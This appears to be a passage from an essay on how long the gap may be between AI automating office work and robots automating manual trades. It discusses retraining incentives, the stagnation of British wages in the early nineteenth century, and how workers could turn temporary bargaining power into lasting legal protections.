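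The expected length of the gap also affects who becomes a manual worker. If qualifying as an electrician takes four years and robots will be able to do the job five years from now, a redundant accountant who retrains would get one year of work. With a gap of 20 years, the accountant would get 16. A longer gap therefore gives electricians more time to use their leverage, but it also attracts competitors who make them less scarce. This assumes people can predict the gap. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to acquire it, so a forecast that puts automation too early could itself create a shortage.

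Even a long gap does not guarantee that workers will share in the gains from automation. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recall that British wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. Factories needed workers throughout, but the workers lacked the bargaining power to claim a share, and trade unions were illegal for much of the period. Most working men in Britain could not vote until late in the nineteenth century. Combining current forecasts gives a gap of 8 to 27 years, which is shorter than those four decades of stagnant wages.

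Workers with temporary leverage face the problem Acemoglu and Robinson described, since an employer or a government can withdraw a pay rise once robots arrive. A law that gives citizens shares in the automated factories would be harder to reverse, as would one that requires an elected body's consent before the government deploys armed machines. Winning either law takes years of organising, so for line crews with three or four years of leverage, already having a union when the boom began would matter more than whether AI replaced soldiers or office workers next.
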